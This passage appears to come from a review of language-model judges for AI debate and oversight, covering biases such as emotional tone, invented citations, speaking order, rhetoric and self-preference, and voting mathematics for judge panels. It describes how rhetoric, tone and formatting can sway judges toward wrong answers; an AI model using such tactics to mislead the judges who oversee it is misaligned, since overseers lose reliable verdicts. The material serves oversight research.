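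Emotional tone was an exception and flipped even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone biased the language model judges of 2026 at least as strongly as it biased the older models. However, a language model did the rewriting and may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional.

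Citations now tend to count against an answer. In the same study, adding an invented reference to the better answer lowered the median decision model's accuracy from 66% to 41%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81%. An audit that puts every cue on the worse answer, as many earlier tests did, would make this look like good judgment. The 2026 language model judges also became less likely to choose a better answer when it had an invented reference. Some of the references were implausible, so marking those answers down may have been reasonable, and calling it a bias would require a test with real sources.

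### Which corrections helped

Soumik compared nine ways of querying a judge. One requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Another presents the answers in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts disagree. A combined method uses both orders and a prompt that requires step-by-step analysis and scores on five criteria. The table shows agreement with human labels on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive.

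| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |

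Asking in both orders lowered agreement for all five judges on LLMBar. Every pair there has one better answer, so every tie counts as a mistake, even if one of the two verdicts was right. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% of them ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method, so some of its gain probably comes from matching those ties. Claude's improvement must have another source, because the combined method halved its ties.

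LLMBar resembles a debate more closely, since one side is usually right and the wrong side may sound good. A debate judge also has to reach a verdict, so averaging its scores over the two orders makes more sense than discarding its verdict whenever the order changes it. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the decision models' probabilities this way, the order effect disappeared by construction and accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

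Step-by-step analysis also weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But it raised GPT-4o's score for preferring the longer answer from −0.04 to +0.26. No method reduced the preference for length in every judge. Since correcting one bias can worsen another, auditors should rerun the other audits after each correction.

Some features can be removed before the judge reads anything. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting, and debates can have word limits, as they did in several of the experiments described earlier.

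### Speaking order and rhetoric in whole debates

Researchers cannot fully swap the order of speeches in a debate with replies, because each speech answers what came before it. They can instead swap the order of two independent speeches in the prompt, as Khan and colleagues did, or compare many debates in which different sides spoke last.

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of debates between people on debate.org, where audience votes decide the winner. They chose 1,300 debates so that each side spoke last equally often and won equally often in either position. A judge unaffected by order would therefore name the last speaker about half the time. GPT-3.5 named the last speaker in 816 of 1,284 verdicts (64%), and GPT-4 showed a similar tendency.

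The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-3.5's verdicts. It favoured whichever side the question named second, an effect separate from that of who had the last word. With the sides labelled "1" and "−1", it declared "−1" the winner in 76% of cases. It was right 82% of the time when asked for the winner, but only 38% of the time when asked for the loser.

The votes are an imperfect standard. In the site's ordinary debates, a rule that always picks the last speaker agrees with about two thirds of the results. Either audiences are biased toward the last word, or making an argument the opponent can no longer answer is a real advantage. The balanced sample reveals a judge's tendency either way, but it can't show which verdicts were right on the merits. The main analysis did not vary the length of the speeches.

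GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and order effects on pairs of answers have shrunk a great deal in newer models. The last-word effect may have shrunk too, but swapping two finished answers does not test for it. The proposer-critic debates described earlier mostly avoid the problem because both sides write each round at the same time, although the transcript still has to list one speech first.

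Rhetoric can sway human judges of AI debates. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one debate between two models about a detective story and named the culprit. The side accusing the true culprit always spoke first in two of the four stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the effect of speaking order can't be separated from differences between the stories.

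It did test four kinds of rhetoric: anchoring the reader on an early claim, fallacious arguments, unnecessary jargon and longer speeches. Side A always spoke first, and either side could use the rhetoric. If *p*(A) is the share of judges who chose side A when it used the rhetoric, and *p*(B) is the share who chose side A when side B used it, the effect is

(*p*(A) − *p*(B)) / 2.

Overall, the rhetoric raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even debate, the side using it would win about 59% of the time, whether or not it was right. The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so their effect can't be attributed to length alone.

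The researchers also used models to select the manipulated debates. They showed each debate to six language model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the debates that failed. Because the debates were selected this way, they don't show how often ordinary rhetoric would sway a model.

### When a judge prefers its own answer

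A judge that picks its own answer over another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface* (a different team from those behind JudgeLRM and the error-detection debates), describe the problem with a simple model. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other one, and *b* the judge's bias towards its own. The probability that the judge picks its own answer is

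P(own) = σ(δ + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

An unbiased judge with a better answer (δ = 1, *b* = 0) and a biased judge whose answer is no better (δ = 0, *b* = 1) both pick their own answer 73% of the time, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a judge is biased.

Chen and colleagues therefore estimate σ(δ) by the rate at which a gold judgment picks the same answers, and subtract it. Their gold judgment combines the verdicts of three strong models from other families. For example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of cases and the gold judgment picked them in 54.5%, so Qwen if anything underrated its own answers, even though it picked them more than half the time.

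The team used this method to compare two reasoning models with an ordinary model built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Each of the three was matched against Llama-3.1-70B on 500 requests.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Gold judgment picks it | Difference | Approximate *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 points | 0.11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 points | 0.19 |
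| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 points | 0.09 |

The last column converts the two rates into log-odds and subtracts them, assuming that all the requests have the same δ. This conversion matters for QwQ-32B because its answers were so much better than Llama's that even a considerable bias could hardly raise its rate further. On this scale, QwQ's bias is about the same as the ordinary model's, rather than a quarter of it. Chance could explain the differences, so this comparison gives no reason to think that reasoning training removes self-preference or makes it much worse.

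Gold judgments contain errors too. The three models agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, and any preference they share with the judge under test would hide that judge's bias. Questions with known answers avoid this problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses such questions and finds that much of the self-preference of strong models is justified, because their answers are correct more often. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own wrong answer, appears mostly on questions that the judge answers badly. It decreased when judges wrote out long reasoning before giving a verdict.

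Even that harmful kind of self-preference may not be a preference for the judge's own text. A judge that believes the coat costs 80 euros will probably accept any answer of 80, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four well-known studies and estimated that the judge's uncertainty about such questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Half of the reported results lost statistical significance. The wrong answer wins the debate either way, but the cause affects the remedy, because hiding the author's identity won't help a judge that doesn't know the answer.

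### Equal answers and outside judges

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to hold quality fixed in another way. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each of the twenty models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders.

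The team measured how often each judge picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a preselected answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored highest, at 74.1% minus 43.4%, or +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 19.3% minus 42.2%, or −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them and three showed no significant effect. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Qwen3-235B scored +0.090 in its ordinary version and +0.124 in its reasoning version, a difference within the margin of error.

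A score near zero can be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but it picked the preselected answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, whether or not that answer was its own. Its verdicts almost always changed when the order was swapped, so the test could not detect a preference. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking also picked their own answers in both orders less than 1% of the time. Their negative scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning models disfavor their own answers.

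The subtraction also wouldn't correct for a style that every judge likes slightly more than the scores reflect. If LongCat wrote in such a style, its judge would often pick LongCat's answers, and comparing them with other models' answers would not show whether other judges did the same. That would require checking how other judges treat the same LongCat answers.

Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference in their medical study. Two models from each of four families answered 620 questions from US clinicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. Self-preference for each answer is the average place the other seven models gave it minus the place its own author gave it. Every model placed its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Three cases show why the simple win rate is a poor substitute for this measure. The places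 are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Ranks its own answer above a rival's | Place from outside judges | Place from itself | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |

Qwen rated its own weak answers higher than any other judge did, although its win rate suggests only modest bias. Claude's win rate suggests the most bias, but the outside judges also ranked its answers near the top. This comparison with outside judges has a ceiling, because an answer in second place can rise by only one place, and Claude raised its own answers by nearly that much.

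Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so it is unknown whether the answers' authors or the outside judges ranked the answers more accurately. The results do show that the choice of judge affects the ranking considerably. Removing the grading criteria made no difference on a sample of 100 questions (1.26 places).

### Names, labels and model families

When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the judge being told who wrote the answer. Likely causes include a shared style and a shared idea of what a good answer contains. In the study by Chen and colleagues, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced a small Llama model's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

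*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing text. The models then scored one another's selections, which still differed enough for a simple program to identify the source half the time. Without labels, the eight judges that used the scale properly showed no self-preference after allowing for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge.

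The judges' preference for their own selections returned when the selections were labelled. The researchers matched selections that a judge had scored about equally, then described each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. On a scale from 1 to 7, selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and the others about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The labels raised some scores and lowered others compared with the unlabelled scores.

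Real model names and the words "your own" had different effects, possibly because a model doesn't always identify its own name correctly. A debate prompt should therefore leave out model names and statements such as "another AI wrote this", but that will not remove any preference that comes from the text itself.

A little evidence suggests that judges favor debaters from their own model family. In debates on school mathematics problems, seven models argued against one another before four judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo as a debater, and Llama2-7B sided most often with Llama2-13B. Both GPT judges, but neither Llama judge, ranked the Llama2-7B debater last. All four judged the same set of debaters, so differences in the debaters' skill can't easily explain why the rankings diverged. This is only a hint, because there were just four judges, all of them now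 old models.

In many newer experiments, one model plays both debaters, so a judge's preference for that model's text favours neither side. Consultancy lacks this protection, because the only text the judge reads may come from a model in its own family. Self-preference could therefore have contributed to the wrong answers that Elasky and colleagues' same-family judges accepted under consultancy, but testing this would require judges from other families.

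### Biases that a mixed panel can and cannot offset

A mixed panel helps most with biases that differ in direction between models, most clearly self-preference. On a panel of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places toward its own answer raises that answer's average rank by about one place. On a panel of eight, the effect is less than 0.4 places. A panel drawn from a single family would give much less protection, because judges in Ansari and colleagues' study ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so the effect of family alone is uncertain. When the debaters are different models, leaving their families off the panel would be safer still.

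Judges' preferences about length can also partly cancel out. In Soumik's table, they range from −0.12 to +0.44 across five judges, with an average of +0.18. All five prefer markdown, so their average preference for it is higher, at +0.53. A vote among them would favour the formatted speech more reliably than some of the judges do individually.

Even a panel made of copies of one model can offset order effects if half the copies read the speeches in reverse order. This works only if the speeches were written independently. In a real exchange, the speeches reply to each other and must be read in order, so if judges tend to favour the side that spoke last, the whole panel will tend to favour the same side.

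The 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues also share a tendency to mark down the better answer when it is padded, and a sensitivity to emotional tone. Differences between prompts explained about 90% of the variation in whether a change of tone flipped a verdict, so some rewrites misled nearly every judge and others almost none. An emotional speech that misleads one judge will often mislead a second model too. Removing formatting and limiting length before the debate is judged is likely to help more with such shared biases than adding another model to the panel.

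## What the mathematics of voting says about adding judges

The hope that several judges will do better than one usually rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every member is right with the same probability *p*, *p* is above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows (two members at a time, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

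With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the accuracy rises to 94.2%, and with nine it rises to 98.0%.

Adding two judges to a panel of three can change the verdict only if the first three split two to one and both new judges side with the minority. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the new judges correct a wrong majority in 6.1% of cases and overturn a right one in 1.5%. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. In Elasky and Nakasako's February study, GPT-5-nano gave the right verdict in only 11% of the programming debates where both proposers were wrong. A majority of three independent judges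 with that accuracy would be right about 3% of the time.

Model judges meet some of the theorem's conditions better than others. A debate about the price of the coat has a correct answer, but there may be no correct rating for the quality of a speech. Most of the judges described so far are right more than half the time on average, but not on every kind of debate. They also differ in skill, and their errors are not independent.

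### Judges that read the same transcript

Judges on a voting panel don't see one another's votes, but their errors may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes that don't influence one another can still have common causes. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the evidence jurors all hear is usually such a cause. Debate judges all read the same transcript. If the critic overlooks the faulty step, every judge reads a debate in which nobody mentions it.

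Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, but on half of the items they are all right together or all wrong together. On those items the panel is no better than one judge. On the other half their errors are independent, and a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8%, so its gain over a single judge is half what it would be if the judges' errors were independent on every item.

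The theorem might still apply if we consider each transcript separately, since the judges' remaining errors may well be independent once the transcript is fixed. But it would then require each judge to be right more than half the time on every transcript, including the misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension. The more common causes we hold fixed to make independence plausible, the less plausible it is that the judges are always competent.

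A weaker version of the theorem avoids the problem. It requires only that the judges' chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger panels are then still at least as accurate, but they no longer approach 100%. Take judges that are right with probability 90% on clear transcripts, which make up 85% of the total, and 10% on misleading ones. A single judge is right 78% of the time, three judges 83.0% and five 84.4%, and no panel of any size can exceed 85%. (Fully independent judges with an accuracy of 78% would reach 87.6% with only three.)

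Even in this version, adding judges can eventually reduce accuracy. If the judges were right 30% of the time on the misleading transcripts, overall accuracy would rise from 81% with one judge to 86.7% with five, then fall slowly towards 85% as the panel grew. This is because a larger panel would more reliably reach the wrong verdict on the transcripts that mislead most judges.

### How much a unanimous vote is worth

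If the judges are independent and equally skilled, the probability that the majority is right depends on its margin. When each judge is right with probability *p* and the majority leads by *d* votes, the odds that the majority is right are (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*d*. For three judges who are each right 80% of the time, a two-to-one verdict is also right 80% of the time, which is no better than asking one judge. A unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give an example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

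When judges share errors, unanimity is much weaker evidence that a verdict is right. In the example where the three judges share one outcome on half of the items, they are unanimous 76% of the time instead of 52%, and a unanimous verdict is right only 86.3% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a real panel of nine models classifying pairs of sentences. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

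Disagreement is normal in a good panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority will be right more than 99.999% of the time. Too little disagreement is more worrying because it may indicate shared errors, but judges also agree more often when the items are easy or when their skills differ.

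### When weaker judges outvote the best one

Independence is not enough if the judges differ in skill. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, all independently. The majority is right in these cases:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1%
- the best judge and exactly one other are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 37.8%
- only the two weaker judges are right: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%

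The panel is right in 86.8% of cases, which is worse than the best judge alone. The two weaker judges correct the best judge in 4.9% of cases but wrongly outvote it in 8.1%.

For the panel to beat a best judge with accuracy *b*, the two others need an accuracy *q* that satisfies

*q* / (1 − *q*) > √(*b* / (1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 90%, *q* has to be above 75% for a panel of three to beat its best member. Weaker judges can still help if there are enough of them. Adding four judges with 70% accuracy to the best one gives the panel an accuracy of 89.0%, and adding six gives 91.1%, so the panel needs seven judges to beat its best member. If their errors are correlated, even seven judges may not be enough.

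One remedy is to give the best judge more weight. For independent judges with known accuracy *p*, the best weights are proportional to the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). Here the weights are 2.20 for the judge at 90% and 0.85 for each of the others. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote the best judge, and the optimal panel of three always follows that judge. Identifying the best judge requires items with known answers, and the best judge on programming debates may not be the best on mathematics.

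The example also shows that a panel's advantage depends on what it is compared with. The three judges have an average accuracy of 76.7%, so the panel beats its average member by 10 points but loses to its best member by 3. A trial report that includes only the comparison with the average could make this panel look like a clear success.

### The effective number of votes

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe a set of dependent information sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For a panel of *k* judges, the usual way to calculate the equivalent number of independent judges starts with the share of judges that are wrong on an item.

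Record each judge's error as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *v* be the variance of one judge's errors and φ the mean correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the panel's average error is then

*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*.

For *m* independent judges it would be *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of votes:

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

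If φ is 0, every vote counts in full, and if φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. As *k* grows, *m* approaches 1/φ, and adding more judges cannot raise it above that limit.

If two judges have the same error rate *e* and are both wrong on a share *c* of the items, the correlation between their errors is φ = (*c* − *e*²) / (*e*(1 − *e*)). In the example with half the outcomes shared, *e* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.12, so φ is 0.5 and the three judges are worth 1.5 votes.

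Kohli measured a φ of 0.391 on the sentence pairs, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes for the nine judges. The table shows how many effective votes panels of other sizes would have with this correlation and with about half of it.

| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 | Effective votes at φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 4.44 |
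| Ceiling | 2.56 | 5.00 |

Halving the correlation between judges on a nine-judge panel adds more than one effective vote, while adding 23 judges at the original correlation adds about a quarter of an effective vote.

The formula assumes that the judges have about the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair. Kohli checked this with a method that does not assume equal correlations, dividing *k* by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and got 2.16. The assumption would fit much worse for a panel of, say, eight copies of one model and one different model.

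A more serious limitation is that *m* describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of models that give stock-trading advice, points out that correlations between pairs of voters do not fully determine how often a majority of three is right, which also depends on how often all three are right together. Zhang's model gives each item its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution. With three judges at 80% and a φ of 0.5, the majority is right 81.6% of the time in this model, compared with 84.8% in the example with shared outcomes at the same φ.

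Other patterns with these figures can give a majority accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%. The low end occurs when all three judges are right on 72% of items, only one is right on 24% and none is right on 4%. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 72%. So it would be wrong to calculate the majority's accuracy by putting 2.18 into Condorcet's formula.

The effective number also depends on how we measure error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes when each label was counted as right or wrong. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators when measured by how closely the mix of the models' labels matched the mix of human labels.

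A high φ also does not show that the judges were trained alike. In the earlier example with clear and misleading transcripts, the judges are independent once the transcript is fixed, but φ over the whole set is 0.48. Replacing a judge with a different model lowers the part of the correlation that comes from the transcripts only if different transcripts mislead the new model.

### A bias that every judge shares

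The correlation φ measures whether judges' errors rise and fall together from item to item. An error that all judges make to the same degree on every item does not affect φ, and averaging does not remove it.

Suppose judges score speeches and all of them give markdown speeches *β* points too many. If the rest of each judge's error has variance *v*, the expected squared error of the panel's average score is

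*β*² + *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*.

Li and colleagues derive an equation of the same form for the distance between a panel's labels and people's labels. With *β* = 1, *v* = 4 and no correlation, the squared error is 5 for one judge and 1.44 for nine, and adding more judges can't bring it below 1. With a correlation (φ) of 0.391, the squared error is 2.83 for nine judges and can't fall below 2.56.

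A majority vote on whether an answer is right or wrong can amplify a bias the judges share. In the May study by Elasky and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 70% of the wrong grids after a consultancy. If nine judges had the same tendency and were otherwise completely independent, their majority would accept 90% of the wrong grids. The formula would still give nine effective votes, because φ would be zero on those grids. It is therefore worth checking how often each judge accepts wrong answers before adding judges, since voting makes a rate above 50% worse.

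### Majority, veto and unanimity

Condorcet's theorem doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms, but a panel can trade one for the other by changing how many objections it needs to reject an answer. Suppose three independent judges each catch 70% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones, like the judge in the first worked example. The last two columns show the results of each rule for 100 transcripts, 20 of them with wrong answers.

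| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 70% | 10% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Any of three judges objects | 97.3% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 21.7 |
| At least two object | 78.4% | 2.8% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| All three object | 34.3% | 0.1% | 13.1 | 0.1 |

The majority rule misses fewer errors and rejects fewer right answers than the single judge. Letting any judge veto an answer nearly eliminates missed errors, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the right answers. With nine judges instead of three, the veto rule would reject 61% of them.

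Which rule is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common wrong answers are. Compared with the majority, the veto here avoids 3.8 missed errors and adds 19.4 false alarms per 100 transcripts, so it is worth using if a missed error is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, the veto would be worth using only if a missed error were more than 24 times as bad.

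Correlation makes the choice of rule less important, and if the judges always agree, the veto and the majority give the same results. If the judges share a single verdict on half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, and judge the rest independently, the veto catches 83.7% of errors with 18.6% false alarms, and the majority catches 74.2% with 6.4%. These rates are closer to the single judge's than they would be with fully independent judges.

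### How many human labels a judge can replace

Developers may want to know how accurate a model is overall rather than whether one answer is right. People's labels are expensive, so developers commonly have a judge grade many answers and people grade a few of them. If the judge passes 85% of the answers, but its pass rate is 5 points higher than people's on the answers both graded, the corrected estimate is 80%.

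Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which for right-or-wrong verdicts is the Matthews coefficient described earlier. If people label a random sample, no unbiased estimate that uses only the verdicts and labels can make those labels worth more than

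1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, however many answers the judge grades. The single judge in the table above scored 0.58, so the factor is 1.5. With its help, 200 human labels are worth at most about 300.

They then showed that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Although the judge catches every error, it agrees with the truth on only 90% of the answers, the same rate at which the model is right. Its ρ² is 0.44, so it multiplies the value of the human labels by 1.8.

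In tests on MMLU exam questions and MT-Bench, the factor for right-or-wrong verdicts stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little, raising the factor slightly above two for one other model, Llama 3 70B.

The human labels are still needed even when a judge's agreement with the truth is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further assumptions, its uncorrected scores would guarantee the right ranking only for models more than 20 points apart. These errors matter most when the new models are better than the judge. If a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and the models are right wherever the judge is right, a better model disagrees with the judge more often and gets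 a lower score.

The same limit applies to a panel, because its combined verdict can be compared with the truth just as a single judge's can. Extra judges raise the limit above two only if they make the panel more accurate than the model it is judging. If the panel makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit is four. A debate could raise the limit above two with a single judge if the critic makes checking an answer much easier than producing one.

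## One judge compared with panels that vote

Most measurements of how much real judges' errors overlap come from short texts, where the models label pairs of sentences, grade short answers, choose between two responses or solve problems. None of the models reads a debate transcript, so the results show what extra votes add when no critic points out the error.

### The 2024 case for mixed panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should replace one large judge with several small ones from different model families. Its panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4, the usual judge at the time.

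The judges first graded short answers to factual questions. They had a reference answer for each question, so they mostly had to decide whether two phrasings meant the same thing. The table shows each judge's agreement with human graders, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
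| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets. It scored below Haiku, one of its own members, on HotpotQA, and on the other two datasets it beat its best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 in kappa. Some of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5.

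The panel had a clearer lead in a second test, in which the judges compared chatbots' answers to difficult requests and the researchers turned the scores into a ranking of the chatbots. Kendall's tau between that ranking and one based on human votes was 0.778 for the panel, 0.730 for GPT-3.5 and 0.667 for GPT-4. On questions that need several searches, the gap between the panel's scores and people's scores also varied less across the graded models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

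Verga and colleagues left mathematics and reasoning for later work, although those are the tasks most like finding a faulty step in a debate.

### Nine judges and the best of them

Kohli tested the same panel of nine judges, which had 2.18 effective votes on pairs of sentences, on four tasks with 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The fourth task used answer pairs from RewardBench.

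| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than it on the other three tasks, although the judges came from seven model families. On MNLI, removing one judge raised accuracy in six of nine cases, by as much as 1.3 points when Kohli dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro.

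On MNLI, 90.9% of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were right, compared with 63.1% of majority verdicts with at least one dissenter. Dissent is therefore a useful warning, but checking for it would have missed the 29 unanimous verdicts that were wrong.

Some of these shared errors are debatable. On the 51 items where every judge was wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators had given the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

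The last column of the table comes from a simulation, which works as follows.

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge and group, record how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is correct.
3. For each item, draw nine votes from these records, each without regard to the others, and take the majority.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the accuracy.

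The simulated judges have the real judges' strengths and weaknesses and also do worse on difficult items, but they have no further tendency to be wrong on the same items. The real judges do have that tendency, and on MNLI it lowered their panel's score by 22 points.

However, a real panel is unlikely to recover all 22 points. The simulation measures difficulty by human disagreement, so an item that people find easy counts as easy even if it misleads nearly every model. Kohli's division into ten groups explained 13.5% of the gap, up from 6.8% with three.

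### Why better weights helped so little

Kohli tried to close the gap by giving some judges' votes more weight. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree and disagree, without using the correct labels. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap there, but lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%.

Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy had even less effect, adding 0.2 points on MNLI and changing nothing on the other tasks. The judges' accuracy on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the four best judges together still had less weight than the five worst. Weights this similar can only break ties, and there were 11 ties on MNLI.

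Another method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, which closed a fifth of the gap, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli considers the method too unstable to count, and concludes that the stable methods close at most 11% of the gap.

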